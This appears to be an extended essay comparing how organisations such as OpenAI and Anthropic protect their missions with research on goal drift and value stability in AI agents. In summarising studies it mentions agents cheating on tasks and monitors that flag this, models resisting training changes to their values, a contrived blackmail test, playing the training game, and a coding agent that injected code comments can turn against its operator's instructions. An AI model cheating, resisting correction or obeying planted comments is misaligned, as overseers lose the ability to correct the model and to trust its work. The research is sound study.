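OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations couldn't pay for its plans, so in 2019 it moved its staff and operations into a for-profit company that the nonprofit's directors controlled. The company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to 100 times their investment. At that multiple, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion before reaching the cap. The nonprofit's new mission statement was to build safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity, and it no longer mentioned freedom from financial pressure.

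On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The press reported that some directors also thought he was commercialising the technology too fast. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. A senior manager objected that the directors couldn't have a duty to let the company die, and one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with their mission.

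Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of the for-profit company, assured OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for them all. On 20 November, 700 of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to dismiss him. Two days later the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Several researchers known for caring about safety, including Sutskever, later left to start competing companies.

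The directors seem to have met the conditions under which an agent should protect its goal. They believed the mission was in danger, used the mission as their standard for judging that danger, and had the legal power to act. But OpenAI needed researchers and Microsoft's computers to pursue its mission, and the directors couldn't make the researchers stay or make Microsoft keep providing the computers.

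In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. The investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap, the kind of pressure that resource dependence theory predicts. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The structure it announced on 28 October 2025 has no profit cap, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft owns 27 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest.

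On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. These rules are far stricter than the ordinary balancing test, but the people who apply them mostly supervise themselves, since all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The restructured OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, with no separate requirement that it be safe. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he doesn't think the omission matters much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He was more concerned that OpenAI might ask them to relax the agreement if it struggled to sell shares to the public. The nonprofit kept control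 in 2025 largely because public officials insisted on it, so its control now depends partly on whether they keep insisting.

### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it created a trust to elect part of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of its directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. By 2026 they had the right to choose four of the seven directors.

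Unlike the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, Anthropic's trustees can lose their power to investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The required majority grows over time because they expect commitment to matter more as the technology becomes more powerful.

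Anthropic hasn't published the exact majority needed to amend the trust, which makes the trust's strength hard to judge. In early 2026 each of the seven co-founders apparently owned slightly less than 2 per cent of the company, or about 13 per cent between them. The founders could have blocked an amendment on their own if it required the votes of more than about 87 per cent of the shares, but they would have needed allies if it required 75 per cent.

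AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. Fried and Reiter see the failsafe as a strength, because trustees who know that investors can remove them are less likely to act recklessly. They also doubt that investors would use the failsafe if humanity were in danger, partly because doing so would draw public criticism. But investors would have to recognise the danger, and AI experts often disagree about how dangerous a system is.

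A trust can also fail to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in October 2026 that one of the trust's four seats on the board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors could not outvote the others.

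#### The pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause work on any model that could be classed as dangerous. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter quote, it said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

The rationale for the exception fits the mission. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one company's pause does little to keep such models out of the world and may let a less careful developer take the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds similar reasoning in the documents for the company's planned share sale. On his reading, Anthropic treats slowing the most advanced AI development as something the whole industry must do together.

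The drawback of the exception is that Anthropic's commitment to pause lapses when competition is strongest, which is also when the company is most tempted to break it. And if every leading company adopted the same exception, one company's decision to continue would release all the others. Whether the exception eroded the mission or only changed the means depends partly on what the pause was for. The exception could help if the aim was to reduce the total danger from AI, but it gives up some of the original aim if the pause was meant to ensure that Anthropic itself never built a dangerous system without adequate safeguards.

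#### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic published the documents for its share sale on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the documents create five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while the trust elects most of the board.

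This protects the company from the kind of takeover that worried Hart and Zingales, because new shareholders can't outvote the founders. But it doesn't protect the mission from the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left.

Anthropic presents the structure as a way to protect its mission from financial pressure. The founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which should weaken their personal interest in profit. Critics quoted by ABC News reply that the company has wide discretion in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of the commitment to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

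### Guardians who do too little or too much

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and suppliers, who pose a greater threat. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". A small shareholder who dislikes a decision can only sell, whereas an employee with rare skills can leave for a rival, and a supplier of computing power can withhold it.

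The chapter applies this to Altman's dismissal and concludes that the guardians failed because they were too weak. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and the employees who threatened to leave would soon have the chance to sell some of their shares. Losing Altman put that money at risk, and some investors considered valuing the shares at zero.

Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. They argue that because the benefit of humanity is harder to measure than profit, nobody can design pay that rewards guardians for achieving it. If investors can't remove the guardians either, nothing stops the guardians from taking a risk that destroys the company and sets back the mission. They think directors who answered to investors would probably not have dismissed Altman the way the board did.

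The two accounts are compatible. A board can have enough legal power to endanger investors but too little practical power to get its way. That may be the worst combination for the mission, because the board can start a conflict it can't win. But the evidence for either account is thin. The employees may have signed because of their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman, feared for the company or thought he served the mission better than the directors did. The harm to the mission is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board hadn't fired Altman.

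The chapter discusses changing how AI companies pay employees and borrow money. They could, for instance, give employees more shares if the company met its safety goals, or borrow on terms that cost shareholders more if it abandoned its mission. But someone would have to measure safety, and some dangers might not appear until years after employees had received their shares. Lenders would also have to accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders to fund advanced AI.

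### Firms owned by foundations

Three companies are too few to show whether mission locks generally work. Foundations have controlled other businesses for much longer, especially in northern Europe. One example is the Danish brewer Carlsberg, whose founder set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises a 2021 study of such firms by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen. The firms were relatively successful financially, and foundation ownership may help them resist short-term pressure for profit or keep to the foundation's purpose.

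Hansmann and Thomsen's work suggests that foundation-owned firms do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but still think of themselves as owners. Directors who are too close to the managers can start to think like them. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees probably won't feel much like owners, since they serve one-year terms and two had already left without being replaced when it was written.

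This longer record is encouraging evidence about control, but weaker evidence about missions that cost money. A school's trust elects the directors of the chocolate maker Hershey and needs the company's profits to fund the school. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk spends its income on medical research and other causes. Directors who maximise profit at these companies therefore usually help the mission too. OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop a profitable product because it is dangerous, and the histories of Hershey and Novo Nordisk don't show what happens when mission and profit conflict like this.

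Some companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a trust and the rest to a nonprofit. Such a company still needs customers and staff, but no shareholder can demand a higher return. OpenAI started without investors but found that donations weren't enough.

### Wording, control and conduct

A lock can preserve a mission's wording, the guardians' control or the organisation's conduct, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

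| Lock | Wording | Control | Conduct | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Kept | Lasted about 25 years, then the independent directors lost their seats | The board says it saved a factory, but Unilever reversed the effect of its decision on Israel | The owner, by selling rights and rewriting the by-laws, though former directors dispute its right to do the latter |
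| OpenAI's nonprofit | Changed in 2019 and 2025 | Kept, though most of the directors changed | Altman returned, and the profit cap went | In practice, staff and Microsoft in 2023; now the Foundation, if the attorneys general agree |
| Anthropic's trust | Kept | Elects most directors, but founders hold most other votes | The company loosened its pause commitment | A large majority of stockholders |

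Control of an organisation has mostly lasted longer than particular decisions or promises, partly because it is easier to specify. A court can check who has the right to appoint a director, but it would struggle to decide whether a new AI model benefits humanity. Founders who want to protect how an organisation behaves therefore have to rely on the judgement of whoever controls it.

That judgement changes as new guardians replace the old ones. An AI system could in principle give its successor an exact copy of its goal, but guardians can only choose people who seem to share theirs. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors came from its old board, and Fried and Reiter think that nobody in 2000 would have imagined their successors fighting Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Giving investors a way to remove the guardians, as Anthropic has done, limits the damage from a badly chosen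 successor. But it also lets investors remove guardians who have understood the mission correctly, if following it becomes expensive enough.

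## What do present AI systems do with their goals?

Researchers can test what makes an AI system keep or lose a goal more directly than they can with an organisation, whose history happens only once. They can give the system the same task many times and change one thing at a time. Most of these experiments use language models, which soon go out of date. By mid-2026, for example, researchers had moved on from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

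### Within a task

A language model works as an *agent* when it can act through software tools, for example by buying shares or editing code. Its operators usually give it a goal in the *system prompt*, the instructions it reads before anything else. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from that goal as it works.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulation step was one quarter of trading. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but never instructed it to switch. For example, the sender of an email might argue that higher returns would help a pension fund. If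 the agent adopted the other goal, it received articles praising its new strategy.

The researchers scored drift by how much pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. If the share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. Some of the drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted their instructions, since an employee who received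 a stream of emails from a fund's backers might also conclude that the fund's priorities had changed.

A second experiment tested whether a means could turn into an end, as happens in goal displacement. The agent had to make money first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its new investments into the right companies in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones.

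In the hardest version of this experiment, the researchers also asked each agent at the end what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named it in a large majority of runs. The agents' stated goals therefore tended to change along with their behaviour, whereas some organisations change what they do but keep their old mission statements.

Experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. Having the instructions far back in a long transcript seems to matter less, because most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past responses with nonsense, agents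 went wrong more often as the nonsense accumulated.

#### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment in March 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift from the agent's holdings at each moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*

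*A* is the amount invested in line with the goal, *M* the amount invested against it, and *T* the total budget. An agent that puts $80 of its $100 budget into the right companies and $20 into the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Unlike the earlier score, which added up investments over time, this one returns to 0 if the agent corrects its mistakes.

Under pressure alone, the newer models did not drift over 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then gave them a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had them manage the fund for another 10 with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently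 recovered. In a longer test that also required a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters.

The inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patients' deaths pressed it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from an agent that had drifted under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier. Drift can also be an improvement, since many people would prefer an agent that treated the sickest patients first.

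In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept making money, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. The models that kept making money may simply not have noticed the change. Habit seems a likelier explanation than deliberate defence of the old goal, since one might expect more reasoning to strengthen a deliberate defence.

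#### Instructions against learned values

An agent that departs from its instructions may be following something it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming requests. In one condition, they used the system prompt to tell the agent to pass on users' records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini obeyed, but when the researchers added comments to the code urging it to protect privacy, it almost always disobeyed. When they instead told it to protect privacy and added comments arguing for keeping the full data, it almost never disobeyed.

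Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini had a system prompt instruction to favour speed over repeated security checks, alongside comments in favour of the checks. By the ninth request, it was breaking the instruction in every run.

GPT-5 mini failed to keep the goal in its prompt, but it may have kept a more basic goal of protecting people's data. This would count as drift in a study that measures only obedience to the prompt, but it might count as persistence in a study of the model's learned values. Either way, anyone able to edit the code could exploit the behaviour by inventing a security concern to make the agent ignore its operator.

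#### Cheating

Agents can also complete a task in a way that defeats its purpose. How often they appear to do this depends on how testers define cheating and how reliably they detect it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI didn't specifically prompt any model to cheat. A language model reads the record of the agent's reasoning and actions and flags violations. AISI checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but the monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

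Like the neural network in the maze, an agent that cheats on a programming test may never have had the goal its designers intended, so cheating isn't evidence that an agent's goal has changed.

### Across training

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, a stage called *pretraining*. Its developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which typically has two parts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

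Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced how models' expressed opinions change during post-training. They post-trained small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, which both now have newer versions. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. In a sample of 100 answers, its judgements matched those of two of the researchers 92 per cent of the time.

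Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. This probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of fine-tuning. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

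The datasets largely explain this difference. About 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so developers can give a model opinions without intending to.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets had less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the values set earlier. Most of the changes they report are small, but one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, compared with 0.38 from fine-tuning.

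The datasets also help explain why this second stage usually has little effect, because the better and worse answers in each pair tend to differ in style rather than in values. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, training with direct preference optimisation raised one model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they marked the opposing answers as better, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition.

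Another method, proximal policy optimisation, left the model's views on immigration almost unchanged whichever answers the researchers preferred. Its formula penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. Late training can therefore alter a model's expressed values, but how much depends on the examples and the method.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models (*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, 2026). They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning but no further training. These models behaved very similarly to the released products in tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

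A trait can be hard to remove even when we know which training stage produces it. In a follow-up, the Google DeepMind team reports that filtering out fine-tuning examples that show undesirable traits often works surprisingly badly. The traits it investigated included expressions of negative emotion and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test.

These results mostly show how models acquire values rather than lose them. A model that has only been pretrained can continue text from almost any point of view, so it may have few settled goals for fine-tuning to replace. Bhatia and colleagues also measured only the positions a model expresses, which are closest to stated goals. Developers chose all the training in these studies, but Arike and colleagues note that some models have acted to keep training from changing their values.

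### Across levels of capability

Omohundro expected more capable agents to have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this trend among 23 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several generations of Llama and Qwen. They repeatedly made each model choose between two outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty.

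They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

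Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function better and were less often circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but the figure was below 1 per cent for the largest models. More capable models also gave their highest-ranked option more often when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time.

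#### The effect of the question

In one example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it picked that every time.

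The preferences survive many other changes in wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, introduced typing errors and relabelled the options, and GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same. The researchers also asked each question with the options in both orders, and counted a model as indifferent if it picked the first option both times. Their method can therefore detect some indifference even without a neutral answer.

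GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal while favouring some when it has to choose. Or the forced choice may create a ranking that has little influence elsewhere. Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that one type of question isn't enough to establish what a model values. *Mind the Gap* found that the problem is common. When researchers allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends", the models did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases.

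#### Consistency in new cases

A utility function that fits one set of choices may fail when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a series about religious freedom might run from permission to worship only at home to permission to worship anywhere. They compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model chooses worship only at home over an unrelated outcome more often than it chooses worship anywhere over that same outcome, its preferences are inconsistent.

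The table shows how often a model passed this test, meaning that no improvement in the series made it less likely to choose an outcome.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped all of these models, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the medium-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't automatically more consistent. They add that companies often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

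A model fails the test if there is a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions, even if it mostly responds to improvements in the right direction. But a model that ignored the improvements completely would pass, because its choices would never move the wrong way. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best scores partly because its choices changed little from one version to the next. It ranked the versions almost perfectly when it compared them directly, so it could tell which were better.

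Two more papers help to reconcile these findings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that a single ranking correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that hadn't been used to build it. But it also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined the remaining inconsistencies. If a model had one ranking plus some random error, and chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model tested broke this rule too often for a single ranking with random error to explain.

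A single utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still get some of them systematically wrong. Larger models seem more consistent when the question stays fixed, and Wang and colleagues also found this with choices between tasks. There is much weaker evidence that larger models have one settled set of goals that they would carry into unfamiliar situations.

#### Preferences about changing values

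Mazeika and colleagues also came close to testing goal-content integrity. They took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently and described a future in which its preference between them had reversed. Larger models tended to more strongly dislike futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. The models only compared descriptions, and their choices had no effect on their values.

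None of these experiments let a model control how it was modified. The investment agents could buy and sell shares but couldn't edit their instructions or weights, and developers decided what the Llama and Gemini models would learn. An experiment closer to Omohundro's argument would let an agent with a known goal choose the training data for its successor. One dataset might make the successor more capable but likely to pursue a different goal. Researchers could see whether the agent noticed the danger, whether it rejected the dataset, and whether more capable agents did so more often.

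## Where does the comparison between organisations and AI agents hold, and where does it fail?

No model in those experiments could decide how its own goals would change, but the leaders of organisations often face that choice. The history of organisations is useful evidence about AI agents only if organisations resemble AI agents in the respects that affect whether goals last. Kokotajlo thinks they are alike enough to learn from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, thinks the differences usually matter more.

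### A company, a person and an AI system in training

Kokotajlo compares a company with a lofty humanitarian mission, an employee who thinks of herself as a good person, and an AI system in training. Each has an official goal but is rewarded for something slightly different. The company needs profits and good publicity, the employee wants her colleagues' approval, and the AI system has to complete difficult tasks and look well behaved to whoever checks its work.

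| | Company | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects among agents | The market | Natural selection | Developers trying out different models and training methods |
| What changes a single agent | Several years of responding to incentives | Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| Slow decisions | Meetings and messages | Deliberate thought | Reasoning written out before an answer |
| Quick decisions | Choices by individual staff | Intuition | One pass through the network |

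He thinks a company like this often rules out any option that plainly conflicts with its mission, then picks whichever of the others brings the most profit, power or prestige, even if another would do far more for the mission. The less clear the mission's requirements are, the more often the company chooses by profit. Kokotajlo guessed there was an 80 per cent chance that Agent-3, the AI system in his scenario, would largely behave in a similar way, pursuing one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others.

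He then considers an agent that sincerely follows its official goal until its incentives begin to conflict with it. He lists five things that could happen, and several of them could happen together:

1. A new goal replaces the old one. A company's board may agree in private that the mission is out of date but keep it for legal reasons or to avoid bad publicity.
2. The goal keeps its wording but changes its meaning, as when an AI system reads "honest" more and more loosely.
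3. The agent routes around the goal. An employee finds it stressful to argue about whether her company is serving its mission, so she learns to keep her head down and finish her tasks. She still believes in the mission but seldom thinks about it.
4. The agent's beliefs change until the conflict seems to disappear. A young engineer who considers the American military unethical may come to think well of it after a defence contractor offers him a lucrative job.
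5. The goal stays intact. Training might have no way to get from the system's present weights to others that would score higher, so the system becomes more capable but keeps its goals.

An agent that checked only whether its represented goal had changed would miss the third and fourth outcomes, because the goal stays the same in both. It would also have to watch its habits and its beliefs about the world. Beliefs are especially hard to check, because an agent should change them when it learns something new. Kokotajlo gives the example of an employee at an AI company who starts by believing that the company should slow down as it gets close to human-level AI. Under competitive pressure, the employee comes to believe that speeding up is the best way to reduce the risks. This change could be a rationalisation or a sound response to what rivals are doing, and the employee might not be able to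 tell which.

#### When goals settle

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system's goals change less and less as training continues, with much more change in the first tenth of training than in all the rest. The system may also learn to "play the training game", doing whatever scores well, so that training stops altering its goals. He isn't sure about this, because common training methods that discourage needless complexity might keep wearing away goals that don't improve the score, and with enough training the result might not depend on where the system started.

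Bhatia and colleagues found that values from fine-tuning mostly survived the next stage of training, which fits his suggestion. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show that the training method matters too. They used survey questions on which most American Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and scored each model by

agreement = *D* / (*D* + *R*)

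where *D* is the number of its answers that match the Democratic majority and *R* the number that match the Republican one. A score of 0.5 means that the model leans neither way. The researchers fine-tuned 11 versions of the small model Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of answers, which gave them scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each version again.

A second round of fine-tuning on a mixture that was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic could remove any of these leanings. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to 0.5. When training included a type of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers, some versions didn't return to 0.5 under any mixture. A possible reason, which Liu and colleagues suggest when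 discussing a related result, is that the algorithm has little to compare if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the model learns little.

This resembles Kokotajlo's fifth outcome. The preference survived training that rewarded a different one, and nothing suggests the model was trying to protect it. An organisation's mission can similarly last through structural inertia, when changing it would disrupt too many routines.

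The researchers also found something like imprinting when they tried to change the trained models' answers. They compared models that leaned Republican after two stages of training. An intervention called "override" flipped 10 per cent of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2 per cent in models that had already leaned Republican by then. An intervention that altered the models' weights flipped 36 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. The models that leaned Republican after both stages may just have had more training in that direction, so the order of training may not fully explain the difference.

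### The case against the comparison

Arbital's page compares companies with a paperclip maximiser that is far more intelligent than people. It argues that a company doesn't protect its utility function because it has no representation of one to protect. A company's staff don't all want the same thing, and an executive may turn down a profitable deal because she is afraid of prosecution. Companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, but their directors and employees won't do everything they could to keep them going.

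Some companies write down their missions and appoint people to guard them. Fried and Reiter describe the independent directors who had this role at Ben & Jerry's. But a mission of a sentence or two doesn't rank every outcome, and the directors and Unilever disagreed about what the company's mission required.

A company also can't alter how the brains of its employees work, though it can train, reward or replace these people, who supply most of its intelligence. According to Arbital's page, very few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. An AI system might be able to improve its own algorithms, including those it uses to find further improvements. Omohundro's argument applies most directly to agents with that kind of control, which no company has.

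The remaining difference is that companies have rivals as strong as they are. They deal with other large companies, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people who think about as fast as the company's own staff. Many of the penalties for wrongdoing also fall on individuals. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the company might benefit, but the people who arranged the killing would risk prison. An AI system with a long lead over everyone else might not have to accommodate anyone. Miller and colleagues expect agents among equals to give up more of their original goals than a dominant agent would. If they are right, judging from the history of organisations would lead us to overestimate how much a dominant AI system's goals would change.

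These are good reasons not to use companies to predict what a paperclip maximiser would do, but weaker reasons to ignore companies when thinking about present AI systems. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent with one clear goal, and its copies cooperate perfectly because the page describes them that way. Developers control most of the training of present systems, and it is much less clear that these systems have a settled utility function.

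### Each mechanism in three kinds of AI system

Whether an organisation is a good analogy for an AI system therefore depends on the system. The table covers three cases: a model that developers train, a system that controls how it is modified and judges changes by its current goal, and many copies of one model working together in different roles.

"Likely" means the condition a mechanism requires would normally be present. "Possible" means its presence depends on how people design or use the system, and "unlikely" means some feature of the case tends to rule it out. Few of these verdicts are based on direct evidence.

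| Mechanism | Condition | AI trained by others | AI that controls its own modification | Large group of AI copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders put the organisation first | Leaders with interests of their own, whom others can't easily supervise | Unlikely: a single model has no separate leaders | Unlikely: the agent that decides is also the one with the goal | Possible: the copies may agree with one another but not with their owners |
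| Rules become ends | Too much devotion to a means, and cases nobody foresaw | Likely: training can reward a habit until the model follows it everywhere | Possible: it could remove the habit, but only if it noticed | Likely: all the copies have the same habit |
| Measures replace the goal | A goal that is hard to measure, and rewards for a substitute | Likely: developers reward what they can score | Possible: it may learn shortcuts from its own past successes | Likely: copies with narrow tasks aim at narrow results |
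| Allies gain a say in policy | Outsiders who can help or harm, and who want something different | Unlikely: the model doesn't normally negotiate over its training | Possible: it may give up part of its goal while others are strong | Possible: the group could make the same bargain |
| Funders or customers redirect the work | Few other sources of something essential | Likely: developers train models to do what customers pay for | Possible: it may depend on others for computing power | Likely: every extra copy needs computing power |
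| Imitation brings new priorities | Uncertainty about what works, shared requirements or similar training | Likely: developers copy methods and train models on other models' answers | Possible: it may adopt a method without foreseeing the effect on its goal | Possible: copies may pick up conventions from one another |
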